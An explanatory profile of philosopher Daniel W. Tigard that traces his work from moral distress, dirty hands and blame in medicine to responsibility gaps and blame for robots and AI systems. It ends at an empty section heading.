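# Daniel W. Tigard's path from moral responsibility in medicine to the ethics of technology

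## Who is Daniel Tigard, and where has he studied and worked?

Daniel W. Tigard is an American-trained philosopher who works on moral responsibility, the question of who deserves blame or credit for what. His early writing concerns nurses, physicians and judges. Since about 2020 he has written mostly on robots and artificial intelligence. He teaches at the University of San Diego, a private Catholic university separate from the public University of California, San Diego. His best-known work is "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", an article published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* online in 2020 and, according to the directory PhilPeople, in print in 2021.

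A responsibility gap opens when an autonomous machine does harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. The reasoning, as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* sets it out, is that designers and users lack the control or knowledge needed to be responsible for what the machine does, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Tigard denies that new technology opens any such gap. He draws on his doctoral supervisor's theory of responsibility, and he came to this view after several years of writing about blame in hospitals.

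### Degrees and posts

Tigard earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Washington in Seattle, where Kenneth Clatterbaugh was his adviser. He then earned a master's degree at Brandeis University, near Boston, in 2012 (Brandeis University, *Alumni Spotlight*, 2020). His adviser there was Marion Smiley, who had written a book on moral responsibility. Both advisers' names come from the acknowledgments of his doctoral dissertation (Tigard, 2018).

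Tigard moved to New Orleans for his doctorate at Tulane University and lived there from 2013 to 2017. His supervisor was David Shoemaker, a philosopher who works on responsibility and moral psychology. Tigard was one of a handful of Shoemaker's advisees who met as a dissertation reading group, and he describes Shoemaker's feedback on his drafts as "relentless". He started the dissertation on a 2016–17 fellowship from the Murphy Institute's Center for Ethics and Public Affairs. He chose medicine as its subject partly because of the Postgraduate Bioethics Conference, which he says "truly cemented" his passion for the field. The dissertation, dated 2018, argues that moral distress has a value that the medical literature mostly overlooks. Practitioners are in moral distress when they feel bad about something they judge was not their fault or was beyond their power to improve.

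Tigard moved toward technology in his first job. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the Human-Technology Center of RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany. He continued to work on medicine there, studying the ethics of medical technology as well as human-computer interaction, according to *Dr Daniel Tigard*, a profile on the website of the research network Novel Beings.

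In May 2020 he joined the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine at the Technical University of Munich, in a group led by Alena Buyx. At the time, Buyx also chaired the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament on ethical questions. His main assignment was Responsible Robotics, a project that placed ethicists alongside people building robots for health care. According to his university staff profile, *Dr. Daniel Tigard*, in his teaching he worked with medical students, engineering teams and industry developers, and he wanted them to see the limits of ethical theories as well as how to apply them. In the summers he also taught at Yale, in the Sherwin B. Nuland Summer Institute in Bioethics.

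The University of San Diego hired him in 2022. Tulane University's *Graduate Student Placement Since 2000* lists him under that year as an assistant professor. His paper *Accepting Moral Luck and Taking Responsibility in Public Health Crises* (2022), which appeared online on 5 December, gives San Diego's philosophy department as his address. He has kept publishing with his former colleagues in Germany. The Technical University of Munich announced one such article in *New co-authored paper* (2024), which describes him as "Daniel Tigard of the University of San Diego".

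Tigard was still at the University of San Diego (USD) in spring 2026. PhilEvents' *Value and Responsibility in AI Technologies*, the notice for a conference at Gonzaga University in Spokane, Washington, lists "Daniel Tigard, USD" among the speakers at a workshop on the ethics of responsible AI on 24 April. Gonzaga also has a record of his session, *Daniel Tigard on the Ethics of Responsible AI* (2026). Neither listing gives his rank, so although he was an assistant professor in 2022, he may have been promoted since.

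### Responsibility as a matter of fitting responses

In the sense that matters for Tigard's work, people are morally responsible when they are fitting targets of responses such as blame, praise, anger or gratitude, for what they do or what they are like. A response is fitting if its target warrants it, whether or not the response helps. A bear on the path warrants fear, even if fear makes a hiker do something foolish, but a photograph of a bear does not. Similarly, anger at a manager who took the credit for your work may be fitting but unwise to show. Blame can be fitting even when it would do no good, and people sometimes gain from taking on blame they do not strictly deserve. Tigard has written about both when blame is fitting and how it is useful, and his arguments are easier to follow if one keeps these questions apart.

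The approach goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", he set aside the old dispute over free will and started from the feelings people have toward one another when someone treats them well or badly. Shoemaker argued that these feelings are of several sorts, so "responsible" has several meanings. He calls the three kinds of responsibility attributability, answerability and accountability. The American philosopher Gary Watson had already distinguished two of these, and *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI systems that support human decisions, takes its terms from Watson and Shoemaker.

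Attributability is responsibility for conduct that expresses what a person cares about and is committed to. For example, if a woman drives an old friend to the hospital every week for years and never mentions it, her conduct reflects what she cares about, and admiration is fitting. Disdain would be fitting if she had abandoned him as soon as he became a burden.

Answerability concerns a person's judgments. Suppose a friend books a group's flights with a forty-minute connection, and everybody misses the second plane. The others can fairly ask her, "Why did you think that would be enough?" because she weighed the options and chose one. They can ask this without thinking that she is a bad person or that she slighted anyone.

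Accountability concerns how one person regards another. A man on a crowded train keeps his bag on the next seat while a woman on crutches stands in front of him. Anger is appropriate because he disregards her needs. Gratitude would be appropriate if he moved the bag and helped her sit. Shoemaker holds that only a creature capable of empathy can be accountable, since regard for other people requires the ability to grasp how things look and feel to them.

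A single act can raise all three. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, an article on human control over AI systems, uses the case of Herbert, a personnel executive with the final say over hiring, who turns down an applicant named April. She complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel finds him responsible for discrimination. The verdict might mean that April and others have reason to be angry with him, that he owes a justification for his ranking and has no good one, or that the decision reflects his character rather than a slip. These findings require different evidence, and a panel could reach one without the others.

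The main reason for having the theory is that a person can be responsible in one of the three ways but not in another. Shoemaker built it by looking at people on the edges of ordinary responsibility, including people with psychopathy, dementia or severe depression. Someone who manipulates his family and has no capacity for empathy may be a poor target for anger, since he cannot grasp what an angry person is demanding of him, but contempt for his coldness may still be fitting. Shoemaker can say that such a man is responsible in one way and not in another, while most earlier theories allowed only a yes or a no.

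Other writers use the same words differently. *Owning Decisions*, following Watson, ties accountability to blame and legal sanctions and makes knowledge and control its conditions. For Shoemaker, the condition is empathy. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, some who write on machines and responsibility gaps mainly want to know whether an AI system could deserve punishment, while others ask who has a duty to explain and justify what it did. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether a gap exists without disagreeing about any particular machine.

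Strawson also distinguishes two ways a person can escape blame, excuses and exemptions. A person is excused because of unusual circumstances. For example, a nurse injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial. She is as capable as she was the day before, and her colleagues would blame her if she made the same mistake with a correct label. A person is exempted because a capacity is missing or impaired. When a delirious patient hits the nurse, nobody resents him, because he temporarily cannot control or understand what he does. Unlike an excuse, an exemption changes how people deal with the person afterwards, whether temporarily or permanently. On Shoemaker's theory, an exemption can also be partial, since a person may lack the capacity for one kind of responsibility but keep the capacities for the rest.

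### Two early papers

Tigard published his first two articles while he was a doctoral student at Tulane. Both are about professionals who have to make decisions for other people.

The earlier one, which the journal *Bioethics* published online in 2015, defends a clinical trial of a procedure called Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation. Samuel Tisherman, a surgeon at the University of Maryland, wanted to try it on patients who were dying from massive loss of blood. His team would cool the patient's body drastically, so that the organs needed less oxygen and the surgeons gained time to operate. Press coverage described this as "killing a patient to save his life". A patient in that condition is in no state to agree to anything, and there are only minutes in which to find relatives. Enrolment therefore had to be non-voluntary, which means that the patients had no say either way. (Enrolling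 people who had refused would be involuntary, and nobody proposed that.)

Tigard argues that non-voluntary enrolment in the trial is morally justifiable. It seemed to him that the trial's institutional backers, including the US Army, based their support on such patients' already low chance of survival. That is a good reason to try a desperate measure as treatment, but a weaker defence of research. A trial also aims to produce knowledge for future patients, and a person's poor odds do not show that others may use her for that purpose without asking. Any defence has to address this problem, and Tigard set out to supply a philosophical justification where the backers had mostly pointed to the odds. The article is about what doctors may do, not how they ought to feel afterwards.

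That question is central to "Judicial Discretion and the Problem of Dirty Hands", published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2016. The problem of dirty hands arises when someone, often in an official role, must do something wrong to do what is best overall. The American political theorist Michael Walzer made the problem famous in 1973. In his best-known example, a politician who believes torture is wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. Walzer thought the order might be right, and that a decent politician would still feel guilty for giving it.

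Tigard argues that discretion exposes judges to dirty hands, even though they are supposed to apply the law and a judge who follows a clear rule can say that the law left her no choice. He started from "Discretion," an essay by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that had been lost for decades and had only recently come to light. Hart held that legal rules have an "open texture," meaning that their words settle the plain cases but not the others. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly keeps out cars, but it may or may not keep out roller skates. In unclear cases like this, the judge has to use discretion.

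Suppose a statute protects "tenants" from sudden eviction, and a family has lived rent-free for years in a caravan on a farmer's land. The statute does not specify whether they count as tenants. A judge may conclude, after careful thought, that a narrow reading is better for the law as a whole, and the family loses its home. She cannot tell them that the law required this, because the statute left the question open and she chose the narrow reading.

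She has no excuse either, since she knew what she was doing and nothing unusual interfered, and she doesn't lack any capacity that would exempt her. She has a justification, which normally means that there is nothing to feel guilty about. A critic of the idea of dirty hands will argue that if her ruling was the best one available, it was not wrong, and she should regret that the case was hard. Guilt would be understandable in a conscientious person, but mistaken. A defender of dirty hands can reply that the family has a complaint against the judge in particular, which a bystander who merely regrets the outcome does not have to face. Whether that is so depends on whether the losing side in a hard case is wronged or only suffers a loss. Walzer's torture victim is clearly wronged, but it is much less clear that a party who had a fair hearing is, and this is where extending the idea from politicians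 to judges is most open to challenge.

Tigard approaches the problem through the emotions involved. According to his abstract, he treats several emotional responses to dirty hands as appropriate, "namely, various senses of guilt", and reworks one of Walzer's examples with them in mind. Distinguishing these senses gives him a possible reply to the critic. If every kind of guilt amounted to the belief "I acted wrongly, all things considered", the conscientious judge would contradict herself by feeling guilty while standing by her ruling. But if some kinds of guilt are responses to having set back another person's interests by one's own decision, she may feel them without contradiction.

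In his dissertation, Tigard applied the idea to hospitals. Citing the 2016 article, he noted that people with professional duties often get dirty hands when their official decisions set back other people's interests or even their own. He borrowed the English philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that it matters what politicians are like and what dispositions they have, and assumed that the same is true of medical professionals. By then he was calling moral distress a "symptom" of dirty hands.

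## What did he argue about moral distress and blame in medicine?

Tigard begins his dissertation with the story of a nurse he calls Maryann, which dramatises real events that someone described to him at a bioethics conference in 2016. Maryann is one of three intensive care nurses who look after a man in eight-hour shifts. He has a history of substance abuse and is in severe opioid withdrawal. Each nurse may treat his pain with anything from ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs to methadone, which is stronger and riskier. The other two have given him nothing, and their notes describe him as "just wanting to get high again". When he begs Maryann for help, she gives him a modest dose of methadone, which calms him. By the time she returns the next day, he has died, partly because of the methadone.

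Maryann blames herself, though she also thinks she did the right thing, because the alternative was to let him go on suffering. Situations like this become common for her. She has nightmares about patients she cannot help, sees a counsellor and takes leave. Soon after returning, she leaves nursing for non-clinical research.

The medical literature calls her condition moral distress and mostly treats it as a problem to reduce or eliminate. It can lead nurses to quit. When the nursing researcher Mary Corley and her colleagues surveyed 214 nurses in US hospitals for a 2001 paper, 15 percent had resigned from a post because of moral distress. Tigard objected that people were trying to get rid of something they had not adequately defined. He argued this in the first chapter of his dissertation and in "Rethinking moral distress", which, according to PhilPeople, appeared in *Medicine, Health Care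 and Philosophy* in 2018.

### What a definition has to cover

Tigard argues that any account of moral distress must allow for varied causes. A hospital rule may force a nurse to draw blood from every incoming patient, including many who do not need the test. Dr Hobart, a palliative care physician, is constrained by her own conviction that she must never kill, which she overrides when a dying patient persuades her to assist in a legal death. In a third case, Maryann faces no obstacle at all. The account must also describe the typical nature of the distress itself, apart from its causes, and explain why it fades in one person and persists in another.

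The last demand concerns moral commitment, which may be firm, wavering or absent. Tigard illustrates this with a second version of Maryann's story, in which the nurses have heard that any painkiller might help the man, put him in a coma or kill him. Maryann now has no idea what the right thing to do is, and she loses as much sleep as in the first version.

Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in *Nursing Practice* (1984). He defined it as the distress a nurse feels when she knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to do it. This fits the nurse with the blood tests but not Maryann, who did what she thought was right. It fits even less well in the version of her case where she doesn't know what is right. In 1993 Jameton added that initial distress involves frustration, anger and anxiety, and that a further "reactive" distress follows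 when people fail to act on it. Maryann, however, remained distressed even though she did act.

Judith Wilkinson, who did the first empirical research on moral distress in the late 1980s, allowed that the obstacles could be internal. She described a "psychological disequilibrium" in people who reach a moral decision and do not carry it out. Tigard likes the phrase but thinks it leaves open the main question of what the disequilibrium consists of. Corley, writing in 2002, traced distress to the effort to keep one's integrity while acting against one's convictions, though Maryann had acted in line with hers.

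These failures count against the older definitions only if Maryann is really experiencing moral distress. A defender of Jameton could say that she feels only grief or guilt, and that the indecisive version of her feels moral uncertainty, which Jameton deliberately distinguished from moral distress. Tigard knows that the term would be useless if it covered every bad feeling in a hospital, so he needs to show that Maryann feels something more than guilt.

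### Guilt that disagrees with belief

Tigard argues that moral distress is an inner tension between an emotion and a sincere belief. He adopts a theory on which an emotion usually combines a feeling, an urge to act and a judgement of the situation. A person who feels guilty, for example, feels bad about herself, wants to make amends and sees herself as blameworthy. In moral distress, the conflicting belief may be that nothing can be done, or that she did nothing wrong and so should not have to do anything. He compares this to a phobia, in which someone fears a spider she knows to be harmless.

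Maryann meets both parts of the definition. She feels guilty for a decision she still thinks was right, and although she could apologise to the family or press for better procedures, she cannot bring the man back. The definition allows for degrees, so she would be a less typical case if she came to believe that her efforts would put things largely right. On this view, her distress will last as long as the emotion and the belief conflict. It can end if the guilt wears off, or if she decides that she was responsible after all, which would leave her with plain guilt instead of moral distress.

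Some evidence suggests that people do get into this state. *On the Prospects for a Blame Free Medical Culture* (Collins et al., 2009) reports a study of how physicians experience blame. One physician described feeling guilty even though "I knew, logically, that I was not to blame".

However, while the belief "I did nothing wrong" contradicts guilt, "nothing can be done" does not, because people can be guilty of things they cannot repair. In that case the conflict is between the urge to make amends and the knowledge that no amends will be enough, and a surgeon whose carelessness killed someone faces it as much as Maryann does. Tigard accepts this. He offers a profile of typical cases of moral distress and declines to give necessary and sufficient conditions, so his account can include the surgeon. As a result, moral distress is hard to tell from very bad guilt in some of his cases.

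### Why he would not suppress it

Tigard thinks moral distress can be good in two ways, an argument he also published as "The positive value of moral distress" in *Bioethics* in 2019. One is that it can reveal a person's character, because how people react to harm shows what they care about. A nurse who felt nothing after her patient's death would give her colleagues reason to doubt that she cared about him.

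Tigard relies on a case from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver hits and kills a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders should comfort him and tell him he is not to blame, but it would be disturbing if this worked at once and he cheered up. His bad feeling is partly irrational, since he did nothing wrong, but it is also a mark of a decent person. Tigard says the same of Maryann and others like her, and thinks colleagues should often praise as well as comfort them.

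The other value is moral growth. Tigard imagines a physician who wants to help a long-standing patient die but cannot legally do so. Through her distress, she learns how much she cares about patients' dignity, and she starts campaigning to change the law. Tigard concedes that she might have learned this from ordinary anger or guilt, but adds that distress offers a more particular lesson, which is what it is like to care about something and be helpless to protect it.

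The argument about character is the stronger of the two. It needs only the premise that people who care about their patients are liable to suffer when their patients do. The argument about growth is a prediction, and Tigard calls the benefits speculative. Maryann's case gives it little support, since the only results of her distress that the story mentions are nightmares and a new career. He accepts that people should try to relieve moral distress when it does too little good to be worth the pain, and that even the lorry driver should eventually move on.

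His practical advice follows from the argument about character. Hospitals will always put people in painful situations, and if a hospital eliminated distress but not its causes, those situations would no longer trouble its staff. He prefers to address the causes, for example by making it rarer for a nurse to face obligations she cannot all meet. He also suggests discussion forums, ethics teaching and mentoring, so that nurses can talk about what they feel without anyone treating them as defective.

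"Moral Distress as a Symptom of Dirty Hands", published in *Res Publica* in 2019, connects this with Tigard's earlier work on officials who must do wrong to achieve the best outcome. Dr Hobart's case is similar, because she breaks one of her own rules in helping her patient and feels guilty about breaking it. Tigard also argued there that the only comfort for morally distressed people may be knowing that others have blamed themselves when they did not quite deserve it. In some cases, he suggests, only someone who has been through something similar can offer that comfort.

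### Taking the blame after a medical error

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the United States. It traced many errors to systemic faults such as understaffing, and reformers concluded that hospitals should stop looking for culprits and replace a "culture of blame" with a "culture of safety". One of them, the nurse specialist Lisa Day, argued in 2010 that staff who expect punishment from management will hide their mistakes, which prevents anyone from learning from them.

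Tigard replies that medicine without blame is impossible, unnecessary and undesirable. He thinks it is impossible because practitioners who care about their patients will blame themselves, and if they did not, patients and colleagues would have more reason to blame them. In support of the claim about self-blame, Collins and colleagues found it deeply ingrained among physicians, who had trouble seeing errors as products of a system. Tigard thinks blame-free medicine is unnecessary because hospitals can improve safety with or without blame. He thinks it is undesirable because an apology from someone who feels no guilt or regret is worth little, and without a proper apology a patient has little to forgive.

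Day is mainly worried about what managers do to staff, while Tigard mainly defends what staff feel about themselves. These positions are partly compatible, since a hospital could promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake and still expect a doctor to be sorry. But they disagree about shame, which Day also wants to eliminate and Tigard counts among the useful forms of self-blame.

He develops his own proposal through two cases. Dr Robert gives a diabetic patient insulin without noticing that a nurse has already done so, and the patient has an unpleasant but temporary reaction. Dr Robert could have checked, and she owes an apology. Martha is an oncology nurse on an understaffed ward with five patients, two of whom suddenly need life-saving attention. She goes to one, and the other has a cardiac arrest and dies. The question is whether Martha should apologise too, even though she did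 as well as anyone could.

Tigard's answer draws on a 2018 example from the philosopher Elinor Mason, in which Perdita borrows a necklace that means a great deal to her friend and forgets where she put it. If she tells her friend that it was just a glitch, she will hurt her again. Mason argues that close relationships involve duties that require emotional investment, and that someone invested in this way will feel remorse even for a failure she did not intend. Perdita takes responsibility for the loss by treating it as her own doing, and so keeps her friend's trust.

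Tigard keeps this structure and changes three things. He sees no reason to insist on remorse, since the friend would hardly think less of Perdita for feeling guilt, shame or regret instead. He extends the idea from friends and spouses to professionals, because patients depend on nurses and doctors for things at least as important as a necklace. He also thinks Perdita accepts responsibility rather than takes it, because the loss was entirely her fault. Martha can take responsibility because her patient died as a result of the hospital having too few nurses.

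When the family asks Martha what happened, she should show them that the death weighs on her and that she wants to prevent another, rather than rely on her excuse, even though it is a good one. This puts her moral distress to use, since she blames herself while believing that she was not at fault. The family sees that she takes their loss seriously and has some reason to think that the next patient will be safer. They may also find it easier to forgive and move on.

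Tigard bases part of this argument on surveys, including a 1994 study in which about 40 percent of people who had brought malpractice claims said they would not have felt the need to sue if they had received an apology. He points out in a note that what claimants say about an apology they never got does not show that apologies reduce lawsuits. It also does not show that the apology must come with self-blame. Shoemaker suggested that a convincing appearance of self-blame might do as well. Tigard answered that people are good at spotting fakes, but admitted that this was an intuition.

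Martha's case is also difficult because the staffing is both her excuse and the explanation for what happened. The family needs to know about it if they want to complain to those responsible, and a nurse who accepts too much of the blame may protect the management. She could tell them about the staffing as a fact and not as her defence, but that would be a delicate conversation with people who have just lost a relative.

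### The objection that medicine is a team sport

In *Taking the blame* (2019), the article version published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Tigard acknowledges that self-blame can harm practitioners psychologically, but his critics thought he had not taken this harm seriously enough. In *Blame and its consequences for healthcare professionals*, Duthie, Fischer and Frankel (2019) agreed with him that staff should express regret and apologise sincerely, but argued that telling them to go on taking the blame "flies in the face of existing science" and could hurt more than it helps. They gave examples of the damage self-blame can do to practitioners and called medicine a "team sport", which suggests that it is inaccurate as well as cruel to ask one person to carry the guilt for a team's error.

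Tigard's reply, *Taking one for the team*, came out online in October 2019 and in print in 2020. He answered that his critics had misunderstood what he was demanding and of whom. In *But it's not my fault* (2019), a blog post about the exchange, he explained that the person who takes the blame need not be the one who made the mistake, and in many cases should not be, because that person has probably suffered enough. A representative of the clinic can take it instead. Staff with burnout or compassion fatigue have in a sense become patients themselves, and nobody should put more blame on them. He also favoured a "pluralistic approach", in which the hospital repairs its systems and someone still faces the family in person, since families who hear only about "the system" may feel that everyone is passing the responsibility along.

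Having a representative take the blame answers the charge of cruelty but weakens the original argument. Part of the case for self-blame was that guilt moves people to change how they work. If a department head takes the blame for Dr Robert's insulin error, that does not make Dr Robert check the chart next time. It is also less clear what a representative would feel. Tigard's example is Barack Obama's tears after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, which many people would see as grief rather than self-blame. If grief and a serious promise to do better are enough for the family, then Tigard and his critics are close to agreement, as he suggested, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "blame".

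### Bad luck in a pandemic

Maryann's patient might have slept through the night and woken up better. Nobody would then have blamed Maryann, though she would have made the same decision with the same care. Philosophers call it moral luck when judgments of a person, by others or by herself, depend partly on things she did not control. In the 2023 article on public health crises, Tigard extended the idea from hospitals to the general public.

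Tigard considered people who broke the provisional rules of the coronavirus pandemic and unintentionally harmed someone. If two men each go to a forbidden birthday party, and one gives the virus to a guest who dies while the other infects nobody, both have taken the same risk. One might therefore think they deserve the same blame and the first man's extra guilt is pointless. In the same issue of the journal, *Pandemic rule breakers moral luck and blaming the blameworthy* (2022) discusses the philosopher Roger Crisp, who considers moral luck an outdated notion because it relies on questionable ideas about blame and retribution. The article argues that Crisp misconstrues moral luck.

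Tigard takes moral luck seriously and asks what good the guilt might do. He argues that people in the first man's position show the importance of taking responsibility, and he suggests that such cases "may provide new opportunities to show solidarity". He used the same reasoning for Martha, but she did nothing wrong, whereas the man at the party broke a rule and so has some blame to accept before he takes on any more. This makes the argument easier to believe in his case, but it also means his case does less to show that wholly innocent people should blame themselves.

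### Compassion fatigue

Tigard argues in his last chapter that moral distress differs in kind from compassion fatigue, the exhaustion of looking after people who are suffering, and that hospitals should worry much more about compassion fatigue. Researchers often discuss the two together. The trauma psychologist Charles Figley called compassion fatigue "the cost of caring", and Carla Joinson described it in 1992 after talking to nurses, some of whom had grown cold and "stopped crying over patients".

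His reason is the difference between an excuse and an exemption. Dr Hobart is morally distressed, but her capacities are intact. She can feel for her patient, act on things she cares about, and give reasons for her decision. The same is true of Maryann. If either escapes blame, it is because of her situation. Dr Hobart faced two demands and could not meet both, and Maryann had a lot of bad luck. Moral distress is a sign that someone may have this kind of excuse.

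A nurse with full compassion fatigue no longer feels what her patients feel and has trouble treating their goals as worth pursuing. On Shoemaker's theory, a person who can do neither is exempt from accountability, so both anger and gratitude toward her are out of place. Tigard even compares her to a psychopath, though he hopes her impairment is milder. People may still disdain her coldness, and they can usually ask her for her reasons. But she cannot take the blame for anyone, because she has no guilt or regret to show a grieving family.

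For this condition, Tigard does recommend treating the person. He argues that hospitals should find out how much empathy she has lost and try to restore it, with time off and support in milder cases. He also raises the possibility of hiring requirements and periodic checks for the most demanding posts, though he expects little enthusiasm for them during a nursing shortage.

The evidence is too weak to support an exemption from blame. The studies Tigard cites report that exhausted staff become desensitised and less interested in other people's suffering, but not that they become unable to understand it. A tired nurse who snaps at a frightened patient may still understand why the patient is angry, in which case the anger is fair. Tigard notes that researchers seldom specify what they mean by empathy, and that claims of its permanent loss are tentative.

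The two conditions may also not be fully separate in practice, since one study he cites found that they tend to occur together. Maryann started with guilt and nightmares and ended up completely burned out. If prolonged moral distress helps wear out a nurse's compassion, a hospital cannot safely ignore the distress while it works on staffing.

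## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he say about responsibility for machines?

Tigard began writing about machines while his work on hospitals was still coming out. In 2019 he published articles on taking the blame and on the value of moral distress, and in July of that year he submitted a paper on robots to the journal *AI & Society* with two colleagues at Aachen, Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel. He kept his theories of moral agency and responsibility and, according to his profile at Novel Beings, applied them to emerging technology.

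### Blaming robots

In *Socially responsive technologies*, Tigard, Conradie and Nagel (2020) begin by noting that people talk and act as if they blame or praise their devices. A security robot that injured a toddler at a Californian shopping centre in 2016 provoked outrage, and players in laboratory experiments have blamed the computer for a lost game. Tigard and his co-authors accept that such blame does not fit its target, and ask whether designers should discourage the habit or build some machines that can respond to it.

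The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would discourage giving machines human-like features, because she argues that these lead people to treat an artefact as if it had moral standing. A set of robotics principles she helped to write gives the example of a child who comes to love a toy robot, whose maker then announces that it has needs the family must pay for. Tigard and colleagues answer that one has to weigh this risk against the good such machines can do, for instance in caring for elderly people or teaching autistic children. They also have in mind a modest kind of machine that would recognise its user's reactions, work out what had gone wrong and offer a remedy, without simulating feelings. A supermarket checkout, for example, could do this for the customer using it and ignore the rest of the shop.

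They then compare four possible futures. If machines stay unresponsive and people stop reacting to them, people may get used to being unresponsive with one another. If machines stay unresponsive and people go on blaming them, which is roughly the present situation, the blame has no effect on them and children may learn not to bother blaming. Building responsive machines would have little point if nobody praised or blamed them. And people are unlikely to blame even a responsive machine as fully as they blame each other, since they already soften their reactions to children and animals. The paper therefore recommends a middle course in which both the machines and people's habits change.

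All this assumes that how people treat machines affects how they treat each other, and the evidence for that is thin. In an experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, participants ordered a robot to knock down towers of blocks, including a red one it had said it was proud of building. When the robot obeyed without protest, all ten participants had it destroy the red tower. When it pleaded and sobbed, six out of ten did, and everyone hesitated. A robot's protest can make people less willing to follow an experimenter's instructions, but that is little evidence of how they will later treat a colleague. The authors call their support "tentative" and ask for long-term studies.

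### Matthias's argument for a gap

Two months after the Aachen paper came out, Tigard turned to the question of who is responsible when a machine does serious harm. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he answered an argument that Andreas Matthias had published in 2004.

Matthias holds that responsibility requires control and knowledge. The maker of a lift usually has both, because the lift does what its maker built it to do. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument, the less people can control such a machine or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

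The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons that a machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer punishment. On his account, it would also be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander if a weapon fired on civilians even though the programmers had taken every precaution and the commander could not have foreseen it. That would leave nobody responsible for the deaths, although it seems somebody ought to be.

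The gap at issue here is moral. A court can order a company to pay for a death without settling whether anyone deserves blame. Courts have long dealt with deaths caused by robots, and Tigard cites a case in which an American jury awarded $10 million in 1983.

He divides those who accept Matthias's conclusion into pessimists and optimists. The pessimists want to scale back AI systems drastically or halt them. The optimists think society can bridge the gap, and many writers try to do so by finding a human to answer for the machine, such as its designer, its user or a regulator.

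### Why Tigard denies it

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that the two camps share. For Matthias, whether anyone is responsible depends on what people knew and controlled when the machine acted. Tigard describes responsibility as "a dynamic and flexible process" that can include new technological entities. People already adjust it to whoever they are dealing with. They scold a four-year-old for hitting his sister, but not as they would scold an adult, and they don't conclude from this difference that young children create a responsibility gap.

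Because Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, showing that no one is responsible is also harder than Matthias suggests. Suppose a hospital uses a program to read chest scans. The program marks a woman's scan as clear, the radiologist accepts the result, and eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible all along.

The woman will want to know why this happened, which is a question of answerability. The radiologist can explain why she trusted the program and the hospital can explain why it bought it, but neither can explain why the program passed this scan, and its designers may not know either. Tigard has conceded, in writing about health care, that opaque systems threaten answerability in particular and that there may be a gap here. That concession is a real retreat from the title of his best-known article, though he hopes research on explainable AI will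 help.

Attributability concerns what someone cares about, and the program doesn't care about anything. Tigard grants this, but he points out that products reflect the values of the people who design and use them. If the company had tuned its program to avoid false alarms, knowing that it would miss more tumours, the error would reflect the company's values, and disdain would be fitting. He wants clinics to look at the "character" of a product before they adopt it. For example, a program that recommends cancer treatments may not account for patients who want only palliative care.

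Accountability depends on whether anyone disregarded her. If a manager had ignored warnings about the program, she could fairly be angry with him. But if everybody was careful, then no one showed her poor regard, and on Shoemaker's theory no one is a fitting target for her anger. Matthias and Sparrow worried about this sort of case.

Tigard makes three suggestions. Hospitals can explain the technology beforehand, so that fewer patients expect to find a single culprit. Someone connected with the harm, perhaps the attending physician or a counsellor, can take responsibility without having been at fault, as Tigard had already proposed for medical errors. And a program that learns can receive something like praise and blame through feedback that changes what it does next.

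The first suggestion is weak because lower expectations change what seems fitting to patients, not whether their anger is fitting, and a hospital could use the same advice to talk people out of justified complaints. The second would do more for the woman. But if the physician has to take responsibility because no one had it, Tigard looks like one of the optimists, trying to bridge a gap he says does not exist. He could reply that stepping forward after a harm is one of the ordinary ways people become responsible, so a practice that includes it has no gap. That reply works only if "responsible" covers people who volunteer as well as people who deserve blame, and Matthias was asking about those who deserve blame.

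### Can a machine be accountable?

Tigard developed the third suggestion in "Artificial Moral Responsibility", which PhilPeople lists under 2021. There he discusses Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach's work on "artificial moral agents", machines whose behaviour matters morally although they fall far short of human agency. A car that keeps to a safe speed is a simple example. Tigard is less interested in whether such machines are agents than in how people might hold them responsible.

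Tigard contrasts two approaches. People who take what he calls the property view look inside the machine for qualities such as consciousness and empathy, and don't find them. He prefers the process view, which treats responsibility as a matter of relationships and interactions. People praise and blame partly to encourage or discourage behaviour, and a machine that learns from such responses can take part in that process.

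This is hard to reconcile with his dissertation, which exempted the nurse with full compassion fatigue from accountability because she had lost her empathy. A scan-reading program never had any empathy, so by the same standard it is exempt too. If the program is accountable because feedback improves it, the nurse may be accountable as well, since a reprimand might improve her work, and she would no longer be exempt. If accountability still requires empathy, the program is accountable only in an extended sense, and correcting it is more like marking an email as spam than being angry with someone. This conflict is an inference from comparing the two works.

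Tigard's other writing from 2021 supports the second reading. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) says it will be difficult to hold anyone or anything to account for technological harms, because very often no one deserves it. He adds that responses such as anger make sense only if their target can hear and understand them. John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, had already interviewed him in 2020 for the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions. The topics listed for the episode, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, included whether it is "overly metaphorical" to apply ideas of responsibility to machines, as it probably is for accountability.

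*Robots to Blame?*, a conference paper on social robots, argues that blaming robots not only fails the rational standards for blame but is also morally wrong in itself. Tigard and his Aachen colleagues had already conceded much of the first point when they called the practice unfitting. They defended it by its effects on human relationships, but that defense will not persuade someone who thinks blaming robots is wrong regardless of its effects.

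### Asking devices for answers

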